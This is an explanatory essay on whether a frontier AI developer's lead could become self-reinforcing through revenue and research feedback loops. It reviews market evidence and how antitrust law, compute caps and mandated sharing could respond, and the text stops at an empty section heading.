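# Antitrust, compute caps and mandated sharing as responses to a self-reinforcing AI lead

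## What makes an AI lead self-reinforcing, and where can policy interrupt it?

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Current examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One developer's lead over the others may be temporary, because rivals can copy its methods, hire its researchers and raise their own money. The lead may also be self-reinforcing, meaning that it makes the developer grow faster than its rivals, so that the ratio between them rises as well as the absolute gap. Governments might limit such a lead through competition law, caps on computing power, requirements to share technology or publicly funded computing for rivals. How well any of these would work depends on how the lead grows.

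Much of that growth depends on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, usually measured in chips, arithmetic operations (FLOP) or electrical power. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Inference means running a trained model, either for outside customers (external inference) or inside the company. R&D compute is what a developer uses for experiments, training and running AI that does research for it. Most of it goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Developers also keep algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same compute.

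### The revenue loop

A developer with a better model attracts more customers. The developer uses their payments to buy more compute and train a still better model, which attracts even more customers.

The cost structure of the industry strengthens this loop. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes training a model as a large fixed cost and running it as comparatively cheap. One model can also serve many industries, so the developer with the most customers can spread its training costs most widely. Spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year over the 15 years before the paper. The more a frontier model costs, the fewer developers a market of a given size can support, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, where one supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. But the market for AI is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra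 leave open whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

Besides paying, customers can generate data for training the next model. Korinek and Vipra treat this as a real but lesser effect, because user data is not the main source of quality gains. If the returns to extra data diminish quickly, that data can even help a trailing firm more than the leader.

For a single firm, Cunningham and colleagues consider the revenue loop to be "self-evidently already occurring", but they note that developers fund most of their spending with outside investment and much less of it with current revenue. A better model therefore helps a developer buy more compute partly by attracting investors. This makes the loop faster than sales alone would allow, but also more fragile, since investors can change their minds before customers do.

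### The research loop

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI, mainly by writing code and running experiments. A developer with a better internal model can therefore build its next one sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and expect it to widen the leading developer's advantage as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

Cunningham and colleagues turn that proviso into a formula. Its terms are elasticities: the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Let *s* be the response of new algorithmic improvements to the efficiency that algorithms have already reached, *r* the response of new improvements to AI capability, and *c* the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. With human staff and compute constant, progress speeds itself up if

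*s* + *r* × *c* > 1.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, *s* alone is well below one, because good ideas get harder to find. AI adds *r* × *c*.

To estimate how close the industry is to a self-sustaining loop, the same economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. By their rough calculation, the loop would sustain itself if each extra index point raised research effort by at least 15%. The actual figure appears to be about 9% at most. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude models, which had gained 16 points since February 2025, made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high. But the effect of each point on research effort seems to be rising, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal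 coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

A research loop below this threshold can still help widen a lead. In the same model, when progress is steady, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of research effort, and the two rates are about equal on current estimates. A developer that triples its research effort each year would then roughly triple its efficiency each year, while one that doubles its effort would roughly double it. This connects the two loops, because faster-growing revenue pays for faster-growing research, which can widen the lead even if neither firm has AI that improves itself without limit.

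*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of competition between a leading economy and a follower. The gap between them widens when the reinforcing forces outweigh the stabilising ones. When hardware is plentiful, the reinforcing forces are the rate at which wider use of AI improves the technology and the rate at which better technology widens its use. The stabilising forces are the rate at which knowledge leaks to the follower and the rate at which use reaches saturation. If the product of the two reinforcing rates exceeds the product of the two stabilising rates, even a small lead compounds. A hardware shortage does not reliably help the follower, because a leader that reinvests its extra income can turn scarce capacity into a barrier. Slow investment delays the divergence but does not prevent it.

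Sytsma models economic blocs, not companies, and assumes AI that can replace all human labour. Several of his parameters have no historical precedent, so he runs simulations over wide ranges of values. The results show how a lasting lead could arise, but not how likely an actual company is to obtain one.

### Ratio and gap

One developer's lead over another can grow in absolute terms while staying the same in proportion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* illustrates this with national economies. The output of the United States is about eight times that of the United Kingdom, and if both grow at the same steady percentage rate, it will stay eight times as large even as the absolute gap widens.

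An invented example with two firms shows the same thing for compute. The leader starts with 200 units and doubles them every year, while the rival starts with 100 and grows 50% a year. The last three columns show the result if the rival also doubled its compute every year.

| Year | Leader | Rival at 50% growth | Ratio | Gap | Rival if it also doubles | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
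| 0 | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 400 | 150 | 2.67 | 250 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 225 | 3.56 | 575 | 400 | 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,600 | 337.5 | 4.74 | 1,262.5 | 800 | 2 | 800 |

If a firm with 200 units of compute and a rival with 100 both double their compute every year for three years, the gap grows from 100 to 800 units, but the lead is not self-reinforcing because the ratio stays at two to one. If the leader grows faster and the ratio rises by a third each year, the leader's share of the two firms' compute goes from 67% to 83% over the same period.

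The ratio between two firms' compute matters more for capability than the absolute gap, because capability has tended to follow the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 4.5 points on the Epoch index for each doubling of training compute. At that slope, a two-to-one advantage gives a lead of about 4.5 points whether the firms have 200 and 100 units or 1,600 and 800, and a 4.74-to-one advantage gives a lead of about 10 points. This assumes both firms devote the same share of their compute to training and use equally good methods. The absolute gap still matters for other purposes, since 800 extra units can serve more customers or run more copies of an AI researcher than 100 can.

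Fixed growth rates are a simplification. If growth accelerates, a lead of a fixed number of years can become a much larger lead in output. Forethought gives the example of two economies on the same accelerating path, one 50% larger than the other. At 3% annual growth, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

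Copying works against these self-reinforcing effects. Followers can imitate the leader's discoveries, often at much lower cost than making them. Forethought points to China's DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques, and to OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph that made similar systems easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the outputs of a model that its developer sells, which is known as distillation. A company can guard its discoveries more easily than a country can, because it has fewer competing internal interests. Whether any developer is advancing faster than rivals can copy it is an empirical question. By November 2024, for instance, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead a year earlier.

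### Where each tool acts

A policy can change how much compute the leader has, how fast that amount grows, how the leader uses it, how secret the leader's methods are, or what resources its rivals have. It can also slow the leader and its rivals at once.

| Point of intervention | Tool | What changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of compute | A compute cap is a legal ceiling on the compute that a training run, a company or a country may use or own. | The level that the leader's 200 units may reach |
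| Growth of compute, and sometimes the stock | Competition enforcement lets authorities and courts block mergers, forbid exclusionary conduct or, in some cases, break up a firm. | The leader's 100% growth rate, or its 200 units after a break-up |
| Use of compute | Limits on use reserve part of a developer's compute for a purpose such as external inference, or restrict the AI that it may employ in research. | The share of the 200 units available for R&D |
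| The leader's secrets | Compulsory licensing and other mandated sharing oblige the leader to let others use its protected technology, data, methods or models. | What the rival can achieve with each of its 100 units |
| Rivals' resources | Public compute gives rivals processing power at government expense. | The rival's 100 units and their growth |
| The pace of all developers | Pacing deliberately slows the development of more capable AI, by rule or by agreement. | Both firms' growth, or the capability that they may draw from it |

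Lawyers divide orders against dominant firms into structural remedies, which change what a firm owns (such as a sale or break-up), and behavioural remedies, which change how it acts (such as a duty to treat rivals equally). Compulsory licences are behavioural remedies and often require access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

Korinek and Vipra match each remedy to the force behind the concentration. To counter the data advantage, they suggest public datasets and, in some cases, compulsory data sharing, though they note that privacy law works against such sharing. Common technical standards would make it easier for business customers to leave a dominant supplier. For the research loop, they propose that leading companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most intelligent tools. These two measures act directly on the source of the lead,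 but they also spread the capability that safety regulators may most want to contain, and Korinek and Vipra attach safety caveats to them.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a different set of rules, which would apply to every frontier company and are meant to gain time for safety. One would require each developer to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Another would let developers use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Such rules can slow the frontier without making the lead any less self-reinforcing, because equal percentages do not by themselves close a gap. At 5% each, the two firms in the example would start with 10 and 5 units for capability research, still a ratio of two to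 one.

Timing affects all the tools. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by acting more forcefully later. Intervention works against leads that rest on reinvestment, but it has little effect on established leads that rest on AI rapidly improving itself. In the invented example, bringing the rival level with the leader takes 100 units at the start and more than 1,260 after three years.

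### The two dangers

One way to judge antitrust, compute caps and mandated sharing is by how well they limit the concentration of power. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, control of the AI market will bring unprecedented political and social power. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in technical skill into large differences in power, and that elites could use a temporary surge in power to capture institutions. Forethought describes how a company might gain such power. It would first automate its research, then buy most of the world's compute, then lobby the government and make it too dependent to intervene. Forethought thinks it plausible but unlikely that a company would then outgrow the whole world economy. Even a much smaller company could seriously damage competition and democratic control.

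Racing and the spread of AI also make accidents and misuse more likely. Developers in a close race have reason to cut testing short, and fast progress leaves less time to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Each new holder of a powerful model's weights could misuse them or have them stolen. AI Futures Project argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign states, so a race to superhuman AI could give China the same capabilities almost immediately.

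A policy that reduces the danger of monopoly can increase the danger of misuse, and vice versa. Forcing a developer to share its model's weights would weaken a monopoly but enable more people to misuse the model, and strict secrecy would do the reverse. A uniform slowdown could give safety research more time yet leave the leader's advantage intact. The weight each danger deserves depends partly on whether a few well-controlled developers would be safer than many, which is disputed.

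## Is any developer pulling away so far?

Public evidence does not show any developer pulling away. Several companies release models of similar ability, and a new model usually overtakes the leading one within weeks. But the industry's economics favour concentration, and developers keep much of the evidence about their research private.

### Why frontier AI could become a natural monopoly

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, mainly because training a model costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little. They cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4.

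If training costs *F*, serving each customer costs *c* and the developer has *Q* customers, its average cost per customer is

*F* / *Q* + *c*.

Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving a customer for a year costs $20 (both figures are invented). A developer with 100 million customers has an average cost of $30, while a rival with 20 million has an average cost of $70. At a price of $50, the larger developer earns $2 billion a year and the smaller one loses $400 million. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would in principle be most efficient, because several firms training similar models duplicate the cost, but that it would also have great power over its customers.

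Data from customers gives the leader a smaller advantage. *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (Abbott, 2026) disputes that control of data is a lasting barrier to entry. Developers can replace some scarce data with synthetic data, which AI models generate. This takes more compute, so the barrier may move from data to compute without getting lower.

The number of developers that can survive depends on the size of the market relative to the cost of staying at the frontier. If customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each frontier developer must spend $10 billion a year on new models, the market can support at most six developers. If the surplus from customers doubles to $120 billion while each developer's spending on new models triples to $30 billion, the market can support at most four. Developers also have little time to recover their spending.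 The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in June 2026 that they recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competition reduces their margins (quoted in Willison 2026).

### From one leader to several

By November 2024 rivals had caught up with GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra revised their account to describe "fierce competition". They used a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. It gives each model a score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A scores Δ points more than model B, the probability that users prefer A's answer is

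1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)).

OpenAI's best model was 37 points ahead of Google's, which gave it a 55% chance of winning a comparison between the two. Its chance against the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, was 58%. The products were close substitutes, so prices fell, and OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit. Anyone with enough money could also enter the market. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

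OpenAI kept a larger commercial lead. At the end of 2023 ChatGPT accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, for another 30%. Google DeepMind had 7%.

Fierce competition can still end in monopoly. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed at a loss for years until a few survivors dominated the market and began to earn monopoly profits. They saw signs of a similar shake-out among AI companies. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important role in these deals. Such deals can reduce the number of independent developers even while the remaining ones compete hard.

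### The latest evidence on leads and market shares

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024 and a median lead of about seven weeks.

These durations are for individual models. A developer's lead can last longer, because a developer can overtake its own model. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, OpenAI's o1-mini was the first entry, in September 2024, and its o1 followed in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed them at the end of March 2025. OpenAI had then led the list for more than six months, about twice as long as o1 alone.

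Other tests also show a close race. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, on its Intelligence Index. Meta's best model scored 48. By the end of the month Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58, a clearer but very recent lead. The order behind the leaders has changed considerably since 2024, when Google was second. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among developers in early September, behind the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI.

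Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how far a leader can raise its prices. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. An earlier Epoch analysis, from October 2025, found a three-month lag. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. The lag in months may therefore understate the distance, possibly because closed models improved faster than average during this period.

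Revenue figures do not show a runaway leader either. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put it near $70 billion in late September. If these reports are right, Anthropic was ahead in the summer and OpenAI had caught up by autumn. But the Anthropic figure and the later OpenAI figure come from unnamed sources, and the companies may count revenue differently.

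OpenAI and Anthropic are also strong in different parts of the market. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, a post on the International Center for Law and Economics' blog Truth on the Market, describes OpenAI as the most visible leader among consumers and Anthropic as apparently ahead among businesses. Google and Microsoft can distribute AI through products that people already use.

### Is AI speeding up its developers' research?

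In September 2026, Anthropic published an index measuring the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In a system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

These two findings are compatible, because AI can do much of the work without speeding up the whole by as much. Suppose a researcher spends half the time writing code and half on other tasks, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding becomes ten times faster, a project takes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, discusses this kind of bottleneck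 when assessing Anthropic's reported gains in code output, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The gain may be larger if researchers can switch to projects that need more code and less of everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that the research loop falls short of sustaining itself, because each index point adds about 9% to research effort and at least 15% would be necessary. Overall progress has not visibly accelerated either, as the frontier on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Growing automation could still be hidden in that trend if further improvements are becoming harder to find.

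Outside reviewers have found Anthropic's evidence hard to assess. METR (2026) judged that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff about their use of AI, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and level of detail. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it completely.

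METR published a further assessment on 5 November 2026. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months and considered the risk of still faster acceleration significant. This is a subjective estimate for Anthropic alone, so it cannot show that the company's research is accelerating more than its rivals', and a lead would widen only if it were.

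### Leads that public measures miss

Public rankings mostly cover models that outsiders can use. A developer may keep a better model for its own researchers while it tests the model's safety, reduces the cost of running it or waits for a good time to release it. Such a model can speed up research for months before it affects any ranking.

The frontier is advancing 14 points a year, so a developer that uses each model internally for six months before release would be about 7 points ahead of its public score. A rival that waits two months would be just over 2 points ahead of its own. If their released models scored the same, the first developer would have a hidden lead of almost 5 points, roughly what doubling training compute provides.

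METR's November assessment gave a higher figure for Anthropic's benchmark progress than Anthropic's system card did, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models, according to Globaia. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report also depended on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. The public therefore has to rely on the judgement of the few people who have seen the evidence.

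### Acting too early or too late

In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), Barnett opposes intervention before there is evidence of harm. He argues that technology markets often look settled just before they change. The market share of Nokia's Symbian mobile operating system fell from 37% in early 2009 to 4% in early 2014, after Google released Android as open-source software. In AI, he expects open models, well-funded rivals and demand for specialised models to prevent one supplier from dominating. His earlier paper, *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), found that technically competitive newcomers could generally obtain the funding, chips and cloud computing they needed.

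Barnett's main worry is that early enforcement would discourage large technology companies from investing in AI firms, and that small developers may then lose the money that lets them challenge large ones. He counts 648 investments in AI firms by twelve large technology companies between July 2019 and December 2025, counting a firm once for each company that backed it. Most of the investments went to applications and tools, and they generally gave the investor no control. However, Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI required investors in its October 2024 funding round not to invest in its rivals.

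The International Center for Law and Economics makes a similar argument about rules that force companies to open their products. Truth on the Market's *Act First, Learn Later* reports that in June 2026 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp, before any final ruling that Meta had harmed competition. The same week, Apple said it would withhold new Siri AI features from the European Union, citing interoperability requirements in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

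These objections are strong while rivals keep catching up, but they apply less to the research loop. A frontier model can help to build its successor, which Nokia's phones could not do. Android also replaced one dominant operating system with another, so a change of leader is weak evidence that a market will remain competitive.

Those who fear acting too late draw a different lesson from the history of technology. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission, called earlier inaction over a few firms' dominance "a policy choice", in a remark quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that parts of the AI supply chain are already monopolies or oligopolies. Delay can also weaken a remedy. Korinek and Vipra note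 that a buyer may absorb a start-up's secrets before an authority can undo the merger.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that a lead will become entrenched without intervention, *L* the cost of acting too late and *E* the cost of acting unnecessarily. If early action works, it is the better choice when

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If the two errors are equally harmful, a government should act once entrenchment is more likely than not. If acting too late is nine times as harmful, it should act at a probability of 10%. Barnett considers *p* low and *E* high, while supporters of early action emphasise *L*. *Synthetic futures and competition law* rejects weighing expected harm in this way for complex systems. It recommends the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against serious threats without first establishing how likely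 they are.

### What could trigger action

A government could commit in advance to act when certain measurements show a lead widening. Several such measurements are available or could be with more disclosure.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the top of the Epoch index | One developer leads for well over a year through successive models | It mostly misses unreleased models |
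| Lag of open-weight models | The lag keeps growing in both months and points | Open developers may stop publishing their best models |
| Profit margins on older models | The leader's margins stay high long after release | Developers keep their costs private |
| Ratio of the leader's R&D compute to its nearest rival's | The ratio rises for several quarters in a row | Developers do not publish comparable figures |
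| Extra research effort per index point | One developer approaches 15% while its rivals stay well below | The estimate depends on self-reported productivity |

The length of a lead alone would be a poor trigger for intervention. GPT-4 led for about a year, and a rule based on duration would have triggered intervention just as competitors were catching up. The ratio of R&D compute is closer to what makes a lead self-reinforcing, but a regulator could calculate it only with confidential data from every frontier developer, collected under common definitions. The research measure also needs independent checks, given METR's criticism of staff surveys.

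The threshold should also depend on the action. A duty to report R&D compute and internal model use does little harm if it proves unnecessary, so by the formula above a small risk is enough to justify it. An unnecessary break-up would do far more harm and be hard to reverse, so it needs much stronger evidence.

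## What can competition law do about a lead built by reinvestment?

Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) is much better suited to stopping mergers and exclusionary conduct than to restraining a developer that simply outgrows its rivals, because the law is partly meant to encourage firms to build better products and invest the proceeds.

### Growth and exclusion

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market or attempt to do so. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court held that a firm is liable for monopolisation only if it has monopoly power in a defined market and acquired or kept that power wilfully, rather than by growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident. The revenue loop is lawful under this test because it begins with customers choosing the better model.

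One older case came closer to treating reinvestment as an offence. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand ruled against Alcoa, which made over 90% of the new aluminium ingot sold in the United States. He did so partly because Alcoa had kept adding capacity ahead of demand, so every newcomer faced a large organisation ready to supply the market. But he also wrote that a successful competitor must not be penalised for winning. A frontier AI developer does something similar to Alcoa when it orders data centres years before it has the customers to fill them.

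Later decisions moved away from this reasoning. In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against DuPont, a chemical company that had found a cheaper way to make the pigment titanium dioxide. The FTC's lawyers alleged that DuPont set prices high enough to pay for new plants but low enough to discourage rivals from building their own. The strategy they described was a self-reinforcing lead. In 1980 the Commission dismissed the case, treating the expansion as a legitimate use of DuPont's efficiency. Google relies on the same principle in its appeal against a ruling on its search engine, arguing that the government is attacking dominance the company earned (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*).

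The need to prove monopoly power is another obstacle. Judge Learned Hand thought that a 90% market share was enough, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Courts still seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market, and no frontier developer is clearly above that level. A plaintiff can instead allege attempted monopolisation, but must then prove exclusionary conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success, which fast growth alone does not establish.

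The research loop is even harder to bring within section 2. A model that a developer uses only for its own research is not on sale, so it has no market share. The developer could therefore build a decisive research lead without changing the sales figures that a court would normally examine.

### European rules

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, but a firm may lawfully become dominant by growing. The article is broader than section 2 of the US Sherman Act in some respects. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and unfairly high prices can be an abuse in themselves. But it has no offence of attempted monopolisation, so US authorities could in principle act sooner against a developer that excluded rivals on its way to dominance.

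The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires "gatekeepers" to follow a list of duties, such as letting rival products work with their own, without the European Commission first having to prove an abuse. The Commission designates gatekeepers mainly by size. A company normally qualifies if one of its services listed in the Act has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and if the company has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion.

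The Act's list of services includes search engines, virtual assistants, operating systems and cloud computing, but not AI models as such. An AI developer could still be covered through an assistant or a search product, but the duties would mostly govern how it treats business users and competitors and leave it free to reinvest its profits.

Rules that need no proof of abuse can also be slow to work. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) counts 56 formal requests for interoperability with a single mobile platform under the EU's Digital Markets Act, none of which had produced a working technical solution. The law firm still expects enforcement to tighten after the Commission's first review of the Act in May 2026.

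### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control can stop a lead from growing by acquisition. Section 7 of the US Clayton Act prohibits any acquisition that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The agencies do not have to show that the buyer already has monopoly power, and they can go to court before the deal closes. In the two-firm example from the first section, the leader has 200 units of compute and its rival has 100. If the leader bought a third firm with 50 units, it would immediately go from 2 times its rival's compute to 2.5 times, an increase that would otherwise take about nine months of faster growth.

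AI companies can obtain much of a start-up without buying it. In an "acqui-hire", the larger company recruits its founders and researchers and licenses its technology non-exclusively. According to Mayer Brown, companies often don't have to notify authorities of these deals because no shares or productive assets change hands. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated the deal as a merger and cleared it. The European Commission took no decision, for jurisdictional reasons. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency was examining whether companies must report these deals or are structuring them to avoid doing so. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would make it easier to examine deals that remove a potential competitor.

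A related difficulty arises when a cloud company invests in an AI developer that spends much of the money on the company's cloud services. In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on three such partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It described the cloud companies' rights to consultation, control and a share of revenue, and some exclusivity terms. The staff warned that such partnerships could limit other developers' access to compute and talent, make it harder for the AI developer to change suppliers, and give the cloud company sensitive information that its competitors lack. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

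Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers can strengthen or weaken a lead, depending on which developer gets the funding. Amazon's and Google's money helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. A ban on such investments in 2023 might have protected OpenAI's lead. Authorities have more reason to object when the developer is already ahead, or when the contract restricts the compute available to others.

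Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is a conventional acquisition of a company at a different level of the supply chain. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to keep the platform open. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* treats such hubs as a distinct part of the AI supply chain and puts Nvidia's share of the AI graphics chip market at 80% to 95%. An authority reviewing the deal would have to ask whether Nvidia could use the platform to disadvantage models built for competing chips. Damaging the main distribution channel for open models could also reduce the pressure they put on a leading developer's prices, and so strengthen the revenue loop.

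### Exclusive supply and tying

Buying a great deal of compute is lawful, so a developer may contract for 45% of next year's advanced chips and use them. If the contract also forbids the manufacturer to sell to competitors, it is an exclusive deal, and a court will consider how much of the supply it closes to those competitors. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington said that an exclusive deal must usually close off roughly 40% to 50% of the market to be illegal, but that a monopolist's exclusive contracts could be illegal even below that level.

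In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson did not see a significant risk that AI developers would impose exclusive contracts on compute suppliers, because most developers lacked the buying power and the large technology companies had their own compute. Slawson wrote when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, and developers' purchases have grown enormously since then, so this judgement should be reassessed.

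A rich developer might also outbid its competitors for chips it hardly needs. The Supreme Court made it difficult to challenge such purchases in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). A plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much for the input that it sold its output at a loss, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. A developer that can put the extra chips to any profitable use has a good defence.

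Tying means requiring customers who want one product to take another as well. A company that dominates office software might require customers to take its AI assistant, and so gain revenue for its models without competing on their quality. Mayer Brown reports that authorities in the United States, the EU and the UK are pursuing companies over AI bundling. Tying law applies more readily to large platforms than to a developer whose only important product is its model.

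### Refusal to deal

Even a monopolist may normally choose its customers. The main American exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets, even though it would have earned money from the sales. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because the jury could infer that it had given up short-term profit to weaken a smaller competitor.

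The Court has since kept this exception narrow. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of a competing telephone company complained that Verizon had given competitors poor access to its system for processing orders. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the outer limit of liability. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing, and that courts are poorly suited to setting the terms. Lower courts had sometimes ordered access to an "essential facility", meaning something that competitors need and cannot reasonably duplicate, and that its owner could feasibly share. The Court said it had never recognised this doctrine and declined either to adopt or to reject it.

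In *FTC v. Facebook* (2021), a federal court summarized the case law as a three-part test, which Slawson applies to compute. The monopolist must have ended a voluntary and presumably profitable relationship with a competitor. It must still sell the product to similar customers. It must also have sacrificed short-term profit in a way that only an aim of harming competition could explain.

Slawson imagines that Microsoft comes to dominate cloud computing and then cuts off every AI developer except OpenAI, while leaving profitable capacity unsold. This would probably be illegal. If Microsoft instead moved the compute to its own AI division and greatly improved its models, it would probably be acting lawfully. The case is harder if it moves the compute but its models hardly improve. Any conceivable business reason might then defeat an antitrust claim. This is a serious gap in competition law's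 ability to address a lead built by reinvestment, because a developer that withdraws compute from rivals to use in its own research will almost always have such a reason.

OpenAI's plan to end access to its models for Cursor, an AI coding tool, is a real test. OpenAI announced the plan in August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date. SpaceX's AI business develops the Grok models, which compete with OpenAI's.

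| Legal requirement | Cursor's position |
|---|---|
| Monopoly power | Weak. Anthropic, Google and others sell models of similar ability. |
| An earlier voluntary and profitable relationship | Strong. Cursor was a paying customer. |
| Continued sales to similar customers | Strong, if OpenAI keeps supplying other coding tools. |
| Sacrifice of profit with no other conceivable reason | Weak. OpenAI gives up Cursor's payments but can point to the risk of a competitor learning from its models' outputs or usage data. |

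A claim under section 2 would very probably fail because OpenAI is not a monopolist. Cursor can also use other models, so access to OpenAI's is not essential. The result could differ if one developer were far ahead and cut off every coding tool that competed with its own, but that developer could still cite the need to protect its secrets.

EU law might be slightly more favourable to a company in Cursor's position. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice held that a dominant firm can abuse its position by refusing access to a platform it built for others to use, even if that platform is not indispensable to competitors. OpenAI built its paid interface for outside developers, but Cursor would still have to show that OpenAI was dominant, and OpenAI could try to justify the refusal.

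### What the Google advertising case shows about speed

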